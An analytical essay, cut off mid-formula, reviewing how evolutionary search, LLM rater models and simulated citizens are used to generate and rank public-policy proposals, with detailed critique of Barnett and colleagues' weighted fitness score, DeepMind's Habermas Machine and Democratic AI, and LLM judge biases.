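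The evidence points more towards recombination than a loss of variety as the cause of the plateau. According to a commentary by Chris Adami, as summarised by the BEACON Center, an American centre for the study of evolution of which he is a member, clear chords and complex rhythms both made loops more appealing. The two traits had become closely linked, so mixing two loops was likely to break up good combinations. Science Illustrated's *The evolution of music* describes the new loops as less popular than their parents. The same thing happened to the road-safety packages when a cut separated the speed limit from the cameras. Because the new loops also replaced their parents, DarwinTunes had no elitism to protect a good combination once it appeared. Keeping the best few loops might have raised the plateau, but with so few ratings per loop, the program would sometimes have kept the wrong ones.

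MacCallum put the human time at ten and a half days, or about 11 seconds per rating. A policy search of 15 or 30 generations would stop long before generation 600. But it would usually start with proposals people had already worked on rather than random noise, so it may have much less room to improve before it plateaus too.

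## Costs, public preferences and vetoes in the score

A proposal can beat all its rivals in a vote and still be illegal or far too expensive. If votes are the only source of fitness, the search can't avoid such proposals, so people have to set limits in other ways. They can choose the problem and the first proposals, weight several goals in the score, rule out some measures, or check the population between generations.

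Barnett and colleagues searched for packages of measures against harms from generative AI in the news media. Lay people proposed and rated the measures, experts estimated the costs and had a veto, and one formula combined these judgements with an estimate of how much harm a package would prevent. Their published tables are detailed enough to work out which results come from people's judgements and which come from the formula.

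### Before the search starts

The project began with a list of 50 harms. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write short stories set in 2029 to illustrate the harms, and asked people to rate the stories for severity and three other qualities. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) then ranked the harms by these ratings, with severity counting double. The policy expert on the team replaced three of the top ten, including clickbait, with lower-ranked harms that seemed easier to address through policy.

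The measures came from 40 people in the United States, recruited through the survey site Prolific. Each person read three stories and suggested four things somebody could do to prevent the harm in each story. The researchers merged similar suggestions and dropped those that no policy could bring about, such as families holding interventions for relatives addicted to AI content. That left 228 measures for ten harms. Another 86 people rated them for agreement (1 to 7) and priority (1 to 3). Neither group was a representative sample.

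For the evolutionary search, Barnett and colleagues picked three of the harms and merged more of the measures. The final lists have 31 measures against political manipulation, 16 against unemployment and 26 against sensationalism.

The early decisions about which measures to list limit the search more than any weight in the score. Crossover and mutation only switch listed measures on and off, so an idea that none of the 40 people had, or that the researchers dropped, can't appear in any later generation.

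### Encoding and settings

A package of measures against political manipulation is a string of 31 bits, one for each measure. The experts' veto removes nine measures and leaves 22, which reduces the number of possible packages from about 2.1 billion to 4.2 million.

The population is 201 packages for this harm, 105 for unemployment and 136 for sensationalism, set by a rule of thumb based on the number of viable measures and the average size of a random package. The program selects parents by roulette wheel. Two parents recombine with a probability of 0.80 and otherwise pass into the next generation unchanged. To recombine them, the program cuts both strings in two places and swaps the middle sections. Each bit then flips with a probability of 0.03, so about half of 22-bit children have no mutation. The program keeps the three best packages in each generation (elitism) and stops after a set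 number of generations without a new best.

The published list ranks measures from highest to lowest public priority. If the bits follow that order, two-point crossover still mostly keeps measures of similar popularity together, whether or not they reinforce each other.

### The three parts of the score

The fitness of a package is

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is the public rating. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

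To calculate M, a language model rewrites three stories about the harm as if the package had become law. A rater model then scores the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for severity and magnitude (how many people the harm affects). M is 0.65 times the drop in severity plus 0.35 times the drop in magnitude, averaged over the three stories. For example, if severity falls from 4.2 to 3.0 and magnitude from 4.0 to 3.5 in every story, M is 0.65 × 1.2 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.96.

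C is the sum of the costs of all the measures in the package. The four researchers, whose expertise covers law, policy, journalism and AI, acted as the expert panel. They rated a measure 1 if it fits within existing budgets, 2 if it needs some new funding, and 3 if it needs a lot of new funding or a major change in operations. A rating of 4 means the measure is legally or technically impossible.

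D is the average public rating of the measures. A measure's rating is its mean priority multiplied by its mean agreement, so the maximum is 21. The program standardises the three parts before adding them up. It generates 1,000 random packages and expresses each part as the number of standard deviations from its mean across those packages.

A measure's cost covers only the burden on the actor it names. Fact-checking all stories has a cost of 3 when publishers do it, but a government mandate for publishers and technology companies to check facts has a cost of 1, because the government itself has little to do. The publishers would still have to pay for the checking. Since the rewritten stories treat every measure as a legal requirement, the two entries describe nearly the same policy despite their very different costs. A search for low-cost packages will tend to prefer the version that puts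 the burden on someone other than the named actor.

### Fitting the rater model to people

People can't rate three new stories for every package in every generation, so Barnett and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the rater instead, without retraining it. They prompted it to play five judges, including a venture capitalist, a mother who worries about her family's safety, and a professor of communication. They could then pick the judge, or the average of several judges, that came closest to human ratings.

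Barnett and colleagues first used ratings from the 2024 study, which has 234 stories in 117 pairs, with about six raters each. These raters hardly agreed with one another. Their average inter-rater reliability was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement. If 0.07 is the reliability of a single rater, the average of six raters has a reliability of only about 0.31. Barnett and colleagues therefore asked 109 more people to rate 18 stories, six for each of the three harms. This gave about 36 ratings per story, which by the same calculation raises the reliability to about 0.73.

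On these 18 stories, the model's scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility. Plausibility matters least, because the program uses it only to discard packages with implausible stories, which it almost never did. Given how noisy the human ratings are, 0.79 is about as high as could be expected. But with only 18 stories, the usual 95% confidence interval for the severity correlation runs from 0.52 to 0.92. The researchers found no consistent differences between demographic groups, but a group that makes up 12% of 109 people has only 13 members, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

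A bigger problem is that the search uses the difference between two versions of a story, while the correlations concern the scores of individual stories. A model can correctly score stories about manipulation as grimmer than stories about sensationalism and still misjudge how much a law would improve either.

The 2024 ratings also cover only one policy, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Barnett and colleagues found that people rated the stories 0.38 points less severe on average with these rules in force, and 0.67 points less for manipulation. In the evolutionary search, the rater model's severity ratings fell by an average of 1.19 to 1.76 points. Some difference is expected, because the packages contain other measures and the search selected them partly for large drops. Still, Barnett and colleagues don't report human ratings of the stories for the winning packages,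 which would be a cheap and useful check.

One of their examples shows how a story can improve more than the situation it describes. In the original, a journalist called Jenna loses her job to AI software. The new version assumes that publishers must strengthen the human element in journalism and limit their use of AI. The newspaper is now full of heartfelt anecdotes that move its readers, but Jenna still doesn't work there. A rater model that responds to the mood of the text could score this package as greatly reducing the harm of unemployment.

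The same model, o3-mini, writes the new versions and rates them. Barnett and colleagues argue that any bonus it gives its own writing would not change the ranking, because every package would benefit equally. They also tried two Claude models, which gave lower scores, but the drops were not significantly different from o3-mini's. Their argument holds if the bonus is constant, but not if it grows with the number of measures the story mentions, because long packages would then get a larger bonus than short ones.

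The rater prompt also includes the policy judgement that labels on AI content reduce harm only if they change outcomes, and that subtle or ignored disclosures are weak. This view is reasonable, but the people in the 2024 study received no such instruction, and it may count against labelling measures before the search begins.

### What each set of weights produced

Barnett and colleagues ran the search 14 times for each harm, with seven sets of weights. These are the averages over the three harms:

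| Weights (harm / cost / public) | Number of measures (range) | Drop in severity | Drop in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 1 (1–2) | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 11 (7–15) | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 5 (3–8) | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 3 (2–4) | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 / 0 / 0.5 | 7 (3–13) | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.5 | 2 (1–2) | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.25 | 2 (1–2) | 1.42 | 1.24 |

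With equal weights, the search typically stops at one measure. For manipulation, that measure was making technology companies transparent about how they collect and use data. It has the highest public rating on its list and a moderate cost, and it appeared in 69% of all the final packages for that harm.

One measure reduces severity by nearly three quarters as much as eleven measures do. A single well-chosen law may achieve most of what laws can, or the stories may become milder whenever they mention a new law. A placebo test could separate these explanations by rewriting the same stories under an unrelated law, such as one on fishing quotas, and measuring how far severity falls.

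Half of the final packages against unemployment include the measure "News publishers should not replace journalists with AI." The stories are about journalists replaced by AI, so this measure amounts to forbidding the harm. If the model also assumes that everyone obeys the law, the harm disappears from the story by definition. The score doesn't account for who would enforce the measure.

Two runs with the same weights often ended in different packages, and about two thirds of the final packages were unique. With only two runs per setting, it's hard to tell which packages are real alternatives and which result from noise in the score.

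### Why the lists are so short

The formula adds up the costs but averages the public ratings. Suppose a package has n measures with an average rating of D̄, and the search adds a measure with rating d and cost c. Before standardisation, the two parts change as follows:

change in C = c

change in D = (d − D̄) / (n + 1)

Adding a measure to a package always raises the cost, but it raises the public rating only if the new measure is more popular than the average of those already in the package. For example, the package that contains only the transparency rule for technology companies has a rating of 19.74 and a cost of 2. The second most popular of the 31 measures, transparency from publishers about their use of AI, has a rating of 18.90 and a cost of 1. Adding it raises the cost to 3 and lowers the average rating to 19.32. People want both measures, but the formula counts adding the second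 as a loss of public support, so it can enter the package only if it reduces harm enough to make up for the lower rating and higher cost.

If the harm weight is zero, the best package always has exactly one measure. The most popular measure in any longer package has a rating at least as high as the package's average and costs less than the whole package, so it scores higher on its own, whatever people think of the rest. Barnett and colleagues did get a single measure for each harm when they ignored harm reduction. Getting only one measure is not evidence about public preferences, and finding it doesn't require an evolutionary search, since scoring each measure once is enough.

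Standardising against random packages strengthens the effect. The 15 viable measures against unemployment have an average public rating of 10.9, with a standard deviation of 1.8. In random packages of seven measures, high and low ratings mostly cancel out, so the package average has a standard deviation of only about 0.5. The most popular measure, employing people to fact-check AI, has a rating of 14.2, so a package containing only that measure would be more than six of these package-level standard deviations above the mean. The exact figure will differ because the project's random packages varied in size. Equal weights therefore don't give the three parts of the score equal influence.

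According to *Ratings and rankings* (2011), people often choose the weights in a weighted index as if they measured each component's importance, which they don't, and in most cases no set of weights would give every component the importance the index's designers intended.

The table shows the effect of each part. With harm alone, the average package has 11 measures. Splitting the weight equally between harm and public rating gives 7, and splitting it equally between harm and cost gives 3. So the summed cost shortens the lists more, but the averaged rating does it too. (The runs without a cost weight could also use the nonviable measures, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

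Barnett and colleagues chose the average because a sum would reward packages for including everything. They are right that it would, since average agreement is above the midpoint of the scale for every measure on all three lists, even a government ban on AI-generated news stories (4.22 out of 7). But the raters also showed no sign of wanting only one or two measures. They rated each measure separately and without a budget, and nobody asked them whether they would prefer one measure or ten. To find out, the researchers could ask people to compare whole packages with their total costs.

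When Barnett and colleagues combined the three harms in one search with 62 measures, equal weights produced packages of 8 measures on average instead of 1 or 2, even though the weights and raters were the same. This is probably partly because one measure rarely helps against three different harms. In the combined packages, 73% of the measures came from the manipulation list and only two came from the unemployment list. Because the score averages over all the stories, a package can score well while barely addressing one of the harms.

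### What the ratings do show about preferences

Barnett and colleagues got some findings directly from the 2025 survey, so these don't depend on the formula. Fact-checking, transparency and education were high priorities, while bans and strict limits were near the bottom. The 40 people who suggested measures assigned 27% of them to the government, more than to anyone else. But government measures made up only 10% of the measures the 86 raters put in the top five for each harm, compared with 36% for news publishers. The choice of a transparency rule over a ban in the final packages therefore reflects, at least partly, a real preference of these raters.

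However, the mean ratings hide disagreement. "Employers should not replace human jobs with AI" has a mean agreement of 5.08 on a seven-point scale, but its standard deviation is 2.23, well above the usual 1.5. Some people strongly want this measure and others strongly oppose it, but the formula treats it the same as one that everybody mildly likes. Bridging-based ranking could separate the two cases, though it would need many more than 86 raters.

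### Setting weights first or choosing afterwards

RHEA searched for a whole Pareto front and left the choice between goals until later. Barnett and colleagues considered this but decided that users should commit to explicit weights, for example by valuing expert opinion above public preferences, so that the trade-off is transparent and somebody is accountable for it. A minister who sees the results before setting the weights can pick a favourite and then invent a principle to justify it.

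The case for choosing afterwards begins with how little people know in advance about what a weight will do. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the usual process of adjusting weights until the result looks acceptable "semi-blind". Doubling the weight on a goal doesn't double how much of it you get. In the table, raising the harm weight from 0.34 to 0.5, with the other two still equal, increases the average package from one measure to five. Moving weight from the public rating to cost even goes with a larger drop in severity, although the harm weight falls from 0.34 to 0.25. (With so few runs, that could be chance.)

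*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) adds that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing from actual alternatives. Few people could say whether one standard deviation of cost is worth one standard deviation of public support.

Hayes and colleagues also object that fixed weights shift decisions from the people responsible to the engineers, who have to guess what those people want. A single score makes the result harder to explain as well. If a package loses by 0.4 points, an official can't tell from that number whether it was too expensive or too unpopular.

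Weighted sums also miss some good compromises. Suppose package X reduces harm by 10 at a cost of 10, package Y reduces it by 4 at a cost of 5, and package Z does nothing and costs nothing. Y is on the Pareto front, and a ministry with a budget of 6 would choose it. But if each package's score is its harm reduction minus w times its cost, Y beats Z only if w is below 0.8 and beats X only if w is above 1.2, so no weight selects Y. De Weck and Willcox point out in lecture notes for an MIT course that trying more weights doesn't solve this problem. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future work compare their method with a Pareto search.

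Their accountability argument is good if an institution publishes one set of weights before anybody sees a result. It is weaker for exploring several sets, which they also recommend, because someone who picks a package from the results of seven sets still chooses after seeing results, though only among the packages those sets happened to reach. Exploring several sets isn't cheap either, since at $60 to $180 a run, the 42 runs in the table would cost about $2,500 to $7,600.

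A Pareto search wouldn't fix the averaged rating, because the most popular single measure would still get a better average than any longer package. But the search could also show the longer packages and their larger reductions in harm, and people could decide whether the lower average bothered them.

### Vetoes and penalties

A large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty to a package's score, but a veto removes the package whatever its benefits. If the rating of 4 were an ordinary penalty rather than a veto, one illegal measure would lower the score as much as two legal measures of moderate cost, and a package that prevented enough harm could include it. That would make no sense for measures that violate rights or can't physically work.

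Barnett and colleagues let a single expert veto a measure as nonviable, but the veto applies only when cost has a weight above zero. They left it off in the other runs to show why expert assessment matters, and they recommend that real users exclude nonviable measures from the start. Without the veto, 67% of the final packages contained at least one nonviable measure. In a package against sensationalism, four of the twelve measures were nonviable, including a law against using AI to misrepresent facts.

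This demonstration was almost certain to succeed. Nine of the 31 measures against manipulation are nonviable, so a random package of seven would contain at least one 94% of the time. The score in those runs contained no information about legal or technical limits, so the search could avoid nonviable measures only by luck or because they scored badly on something else.

The one-expert rule is cautious, but it increases the number of viable measures rejected by mistake. If each of four experts wrongly rejected 5% of the viable measures, independently of the others, the panel would lose about 19% of them. The experts agreed only moderately on the ratings (an average kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their verdicts on similar measures can be hard to reconcile. For example, a government campaign to raise awareness about the harms of AI is viable and has the lowest possible cost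 on the manipulation list, but a similar campaign about AI-generated news stories is nonviable on the sensationalism list. There may be a good reason for the difference, since a government that warns people about news stories comes close to interfering with the press, but the rating of 4 doesn't record it.

A veto also doesn't record whether the obstacle is permanent. The panel rejected labels on AI-generated social media posts because nobody can currently identify all such posts. Better detection could remove that obstacle, but not a constitutional one. A written reason for each veto would let a later panel reconsider proposals blocked by technical limits without reopening those rejected as unconstitutional. An institution could also run the search with and without a disputed measure. If the best package hardly changes, the dispute doesn't matter much.

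### Checking between generations

Nobody in this project intervened while the search was running. Barnett and colleagues recommend mandatory human verification in practice, and describe how to spread people's judgements over several stages. Experts would first exclude nonviable measures. The search would then optimise only for harm reduction. The experts would estimate the costs of the resulting packages, and then the public would vote on the measures.

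This avoids choosing the three weights and leaves the final decision to the public. But cost can no longer guide the search, which produced packages of 7 to 15 measures when it scored them only on harm. If voters then remove unpopular measures one by one, they can drop one measure and keep another that works only with it, as with the speed limit and the cameras.

Checking during the search would catch some errors earlier. The three elites are the obvious packages to check, because they survive unchanged and are likely to have many descendants. Each has three rewritten stories, and the original stories average 342 words, so one generation's elites come to about 3,100 words, or 13 minutes of reading. A reader would notice that Jenna is still out of work, and could then lower the package's score by hand, or stop the run and correct the rater prompt before the search runs for another day improving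 the newspaper's prose.

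## Predicted ratings in place of people

Barnett and colleagues used a rater model in place of human judges, as many systems do. People judge a small sample, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the search then uses the model thousands of times.

Organisers usually start by collecting human judgements, such as ratings or pairwise votes. They fit a rater model to these judgements, either by training a network or by adjusting a prompt until the model's answers match, and use its predictions to guide the search. People then judge the winning proposals. If they dislike them, the organisers can add the new judgements to the sample and repeat the procedure.

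This can save a lot of voting. In the earlier example, 200 proposals over 15 generations required 15,000 votes. If people instead cast 1,000 votes to fit the model and another 100 on the leading proposals in each generation, the total is 2,500. But only votes on the winning proposals can show whether the search worked, and neither Barnett and colleagues nor the EvoGens researchers reported any such votes.

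People voted on the results of two Google DeepMind systems, the Habermas Machine and Democratic AI. Both systems use predictions of human choices to guide their search, which makes them the best available tests of replacing human judges with predictions. Neither is a genetic algorithm, because neither keeps a population and recombines its members. The Habermas Machine writes a batch of statements, picks one and revises it, while Democratic AI adjusts a single neural network in many small steps.

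### An election with predicted votes

The Habermas Machine writes statements that people with different views can jointly endorse. A DeepMind team published it in *Science* in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of communication and consensus. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

Up to five people each write a short paragraph answering a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then writes a batch of candidate statements, for example 32. A second model, the reward model, predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate, based on what that person wrote. The program turns these predictions into one ranking per person and uses the rankings as votes in an election. The group reads the winning statement and writes critiques, which the program uses to produce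 a new batch. In the experiments, people also ranked some of the statements themselves in both rounds, and a question took about 15 minutes. Reading all 32 candidates would take 13 minutes per round if each had 100 words.

The election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs and can handle majority cycles. Suppose seven people prefer A to B by 5 to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. The method overrides the narrowest majority, so A wins. A LessWrong explainer, *Habermas Machine*, says the method was chosen because it is fairly robust to strategic voting and because adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't change the result. The second property is useful in any search that produces many similar texts.

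An earlier version of the system combined predicted levels of agreement instead of rankings. Tessler and colleagues object that this assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people and may reward those who exaggerate.

To train the reward model, the researchers had participants rank four candidates for each set of opinions. They split each ranking into six pairs and fitted the reward model to these pairwise choices using a Bradley–Terry model. The reward model takes the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and returns a single number. The training data came from 2,110 people in the UK.

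The reward model has only 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers also prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, to predict the same rankings. According to the LessWrong explainer, Gemini did better than chance but significantly worse than the reward model. Gemini 1.5 Pro is from 2024 and newer models may have closed the gap, but the result is a reason for caution about skipping the human sample and asking a capable model what people would prefer.

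### How people voted on the statements

*Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports experiments with 5,734 participants in the UK, who preferred the machine's statements to human-written ones in 56% of cases. They judged the machine's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's. Groups became less divided after AI mediation but not after discussion without a mediator. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected to reflect the UK population, produced similar results.

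The 56 to 44 margin is modest, and the human mediators were untrained people from the same pool as the participants. They also increased agreement within their groups about as much as the machine did, but they took several minutes to produce a statement, while the machine took seconds.

Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system and report that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. This result is more useful for a policy search, because it is good evidence that a rater model fitted to human choices can pick out texts that people will like. The test was fairly easy, though, because the model was trained on the same sort of short statements that it then had to rank.

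The election can only choose among the candidates the first model wrote, and the system does nothing to make them diverse except ban exact duplicates. The candidates can still contain ideas that no participant suggested. In one session on compulsory voting, for example, the winning statement included a new proposal to invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout.

The original team also used text embeddings to estimate how much each opinion influenced the group statement. Before the critiques, majorities and minorities had influence roughly in proportion to their size, and after the critiques minorities had somewhat more. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, and that minorities need a guarantee of influence in every possible deliberation. A 20% minority would have exactly proportional influence on average even if it got 40% of the influence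 in half the groups and none in the others.

It is also unclear how the method would work with large groups. Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement optimised for endorsement by a thousand people would be short and bland. They suggest dividing the thousand into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in clusters of ten tables. This is easier to check than one huge summary, since participants can read the statements at each level. But if one person at every table holds the same unusual view, that view could disappear from all 100 statements even though 100 people share it. Seating those people together would preserve the view, at least at the first level.

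### Objections to predicted agreement

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them directly. If the model predicts someone's preferences incorrectly, that person effectively casts the wrong vote. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen more often to people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. People over 65 were also underrepresented in the training sample. Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking a follow-up question whenever a prediction is uncertain.

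Participants might also misstate their opinions to influence the predictions. A person who wants a small tax cut could write that they would accept only abolishing the tax. Ranking limits the benefit of exaggeration but doesn't remove it, and Tessler and colleagues say that nobody yet knows the best dishonest strategy.

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right target. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who interact only with a machine aren't deliberating. He points out that the study didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another more. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two other arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the optimisation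 target, the training data and the aggregation method all contain a view of what deliberation is for.

These objections are strongest if the group statement is the final decision, and weaker if it is a proposal that people can still change or reject, as Tessler and colleagues intend. A policy search needs good proposals, which people can deliberate about afterwards.

Another criticism concerns the human votes. In a 2025 letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that the machine's apparent objectivity affected how participants judged the process (summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*). If so, some of the approval was for the machine rather than the text. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same statement and telling one group that a person wrote it.

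### A redistribution rule designed to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used predicted votes to design a rule for dividing a common fund in a game. Four people play for real money. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, up to 10. Everyone decides how many coins to put into the fund, which grows by 60% before the rule divides it among the players.

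Koster and colleagues compared their rule with three existing ones. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule returns each player's contribution with its growth. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the share of their own coins that they contributed. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, and three poor players have 2 coins each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins.

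| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Players respond to the rule, which makes the designer's job harder. The liberal egalitarian rule looks best for the poor players here, but the rich player loses by contributing. Even if he puts in all 10 coins, he gets back only 6.4. He will probably stop contributing, and then there is much less to share.

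Koster and colleagues therefore needed a model of how people play as well as how they vote. They trained neural networks on roughly 4,000 sets of pilot data to imitate human contributions. These virtual players then voted according to a simple formula:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b)))

P(A) is the probability that a player votes for rule A over rule B. To get a, the program divides the player's payout in each round by the coins the player received that round, and adds up the results. It calculates b the same way for rule B. If a is larger than b by 1, P(A) is 80%.

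Producing this difference takes 10 extra coins over the game for a rich player but only 2 for a player who gets 2 coins a round. The three poor players' votes therefore take far fewer coins to win. The formula has a basis in data, because Koster and colleagues had found in pilot games that payouts relative to endowment were the best predictor of votes. Still, some of the winning rule's generosity to poor players may come from this formula.

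The designer is a neural network that takes in the players' coins and contributions and outputs each player's share of the fund. In each training step, it played 512 simulated games against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the existing rules in simulation, and the virtual players cast 2,048 votes. The program then adjusted the network's weights to win more votes. Over 10,000 steps, the virtual players cast about 20 million votes, too many for the researchers to collect from people.

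The resulting rule also pays players according to the share of their coins they contribute, but it gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. New groups of people then played under this rule and a rival one, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

| Rival | Number of votes | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
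| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on rational players | 736 | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62% |

(Koster and colleagues give 2,508 participants for the first three rows, but the rows contain 3,260 votes. Their overall total suggests that the smaller figure leaves out the 776 people in the first row.)

In the most unequal games, the AI's rule won only 47% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not a reliable difference. The AI's rule did beat the human referees, who rewarded poor players too little for contributing most of what they had. The referees were 61 former players who earned £2 per vote. Beating them is a real achievement, but they had practised for only about an hour, which is little compared with the AI's 20 million simulated votes. The comparison with referees also covered only one distribution of coins.

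The row on rational players is the most informative for building a rater model. Koster and colleagues trained a second designer in the same way, but replaced the imitations of people with simulated players that learned to maximise their own winnings. In unequal games, this designer favoured the poor players and neglected the rich one. When real people played, the rich player quickly stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. With equal endowments, the two designers' rules were about equally popular. Both designers were trained with the same search, so the difference in unequal games came from the model of the players.

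The game leaves out a lot of what makes policy difficult. Voters had played ten rounds under each rule before choosing, whereas citizens usually choose from a description. The voters also didn't know whether an AI had designed a rule. Because poor players always outnumber the rich one when endowments are unequal, a search for rules that win votes will tend to favor the poor players. Koster and colleagues admit that in other settings the same objective could let a majority exploit a minority, and suggest adding protections to the score. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to AI researchers calling this kind of work "democratic" when it has only a loose connection to the political meaning of the word. Koster and colleagues do say they are offering a research method, not a form of AI government.

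In a follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) again trained networks to imitate people, in a game where players receive resources from a common pool and decide how much to give back. The designer maximised the players' total return instead of their votes. This avoids having to predict votes, but somebody has to choose the total as the goal, however unequally the players share it.

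### Prompted stakeholders

Both DeepMind systems began with thousands of human judgements or games. A cheaper approach is to prompt a language model to play the people concerned. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a small experiment of this kind, described in its *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025). The prompt contains the policy's goals, its resource limits and descriptions of several virtual stakeholders. The stakeholders assess a draft against their main concerns and suggest changes. The model accepts the changes that improve overall satisfaction, writes a new draft, and repeats the process.

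In evolutionary terms, this method mutates a single proposal in response to criticism. RAND used it to draft a strategy against violent crime and reports that the result was much more detailed and better aligned with evidence than a strategy produced from a single request. Some of that improvement may come simply from repeated revision, so a fairer comparison would give the model the same number of revisions without criticism from stakeholders.

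The virtual stakeholders can be useful as a checklist. If one of them runs a shelter, the model will probably cover what happens to people who leave prison without a home. But their satisfaction is not evidence that a real shelter manager would be satisfied, since the same model writes the draft, plays the critic and decides whether the criticism has been met. RAND says the drafts are suited only to starting a discussion within a larger process run by people.

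### How well simulated citizens match real ones

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports an early test with actual policy choices. The researchers used data from a website where 267 people had compared 67 proposals in pairs during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned language models on the choices of half the participants, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political orientation.

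The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 77% of the choices correctly, and most of the others were near 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also generally did better than a rule that assumes people always choose proposals from the candidate on their side. Adding predictions to a small random sample of participants gave a more accurate picture of the whole group than the sample alone.

All the models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education than for those with one. This held even after the researchers balanced the training data. Such differences can make a model predict the wrong majority. Suppose 55% of voters are conservative and all prefer proposal A, while the other 45% are liberal and all prefer B. If the model predicts conservatives correctly 60% of the time and liberals 80% of the time, it will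 estimate support for A at 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.2, or 42%, and wrongly predict that B wins. Its overall accuracy is 69%, close to that of several models in the study.

The models in the Brazilian study are now old. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) shows that fine-tuning can also produce agents that represent particular people in a group seeking consensus. An agent meets the paper's standard if the group reaches the same outcome as it would with the person present. This standard is sensible for a search, because a few wrong predictions do no harm if the same proposals survive.

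*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence, from a working platform where people create agents to take part in online deliberations for them. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns. It can then join deliberations without asking, write an opinion in the user's name, propose statements and rank those of others. At the time of the analysis, the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

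To see whether the agents expressed their users' own views, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same content:

| How the opinion was made | Number | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| By the agent alone | 766 | 0.745 |
| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

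Agents that hadn't interviewed their users about the topic gave more similar opinions. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the model's default view rather than the user's.

This is plausible, but 33 interviews is a small sample, and people who agree to an interview on a topic may have stronger or more unusual views on it. A better test would compare the same users' own answers with what their agents wrote. Even so, the result is a concern for a search that uses simulated voters. If the agents of 100 people all vote according to the same default, their ballots together provide little more information than a single ballot.

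Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement. None was best both at representing the agents' opinions and at giving policymakers something to act on. The judges were two language models, so we don't know whether the users would agree. But the trade-off makes sense, because a proposal that names a speed limit and a budget gives people more reasons to object than "Make roads safer" does.

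### Order, length and authorship

A language model's vote between two proposals can depend on which one comes first in the prompt. Gudiño and colleagues cite this known bias as their reason for including each pair in their training data in both orders. When a model judges, the program can likewise ask twice, with the order reversed, and count a tie if the answers conflict. This doubles the number of model calls, but they are much cheaper than human votes.

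Without this precaution, a harmless-looking detail can influence the search. Suppose the prompt always lists the older proposal first, and the judge picks the first of two equally good proposals 60% of the time. Every older proposal then has an unearned advantage of about 70 Elo points over its challengers, and the population changes more slowly than it should.

Length is harder to deal with because a longer proposal may really be better. One approach is to extend the Bradley–Terry model with a term for each suspected bias. If P is the probability that the judge picks A over B, then

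log(P / (1 − P)) = s(A) − s(B) + fF + lL + oO

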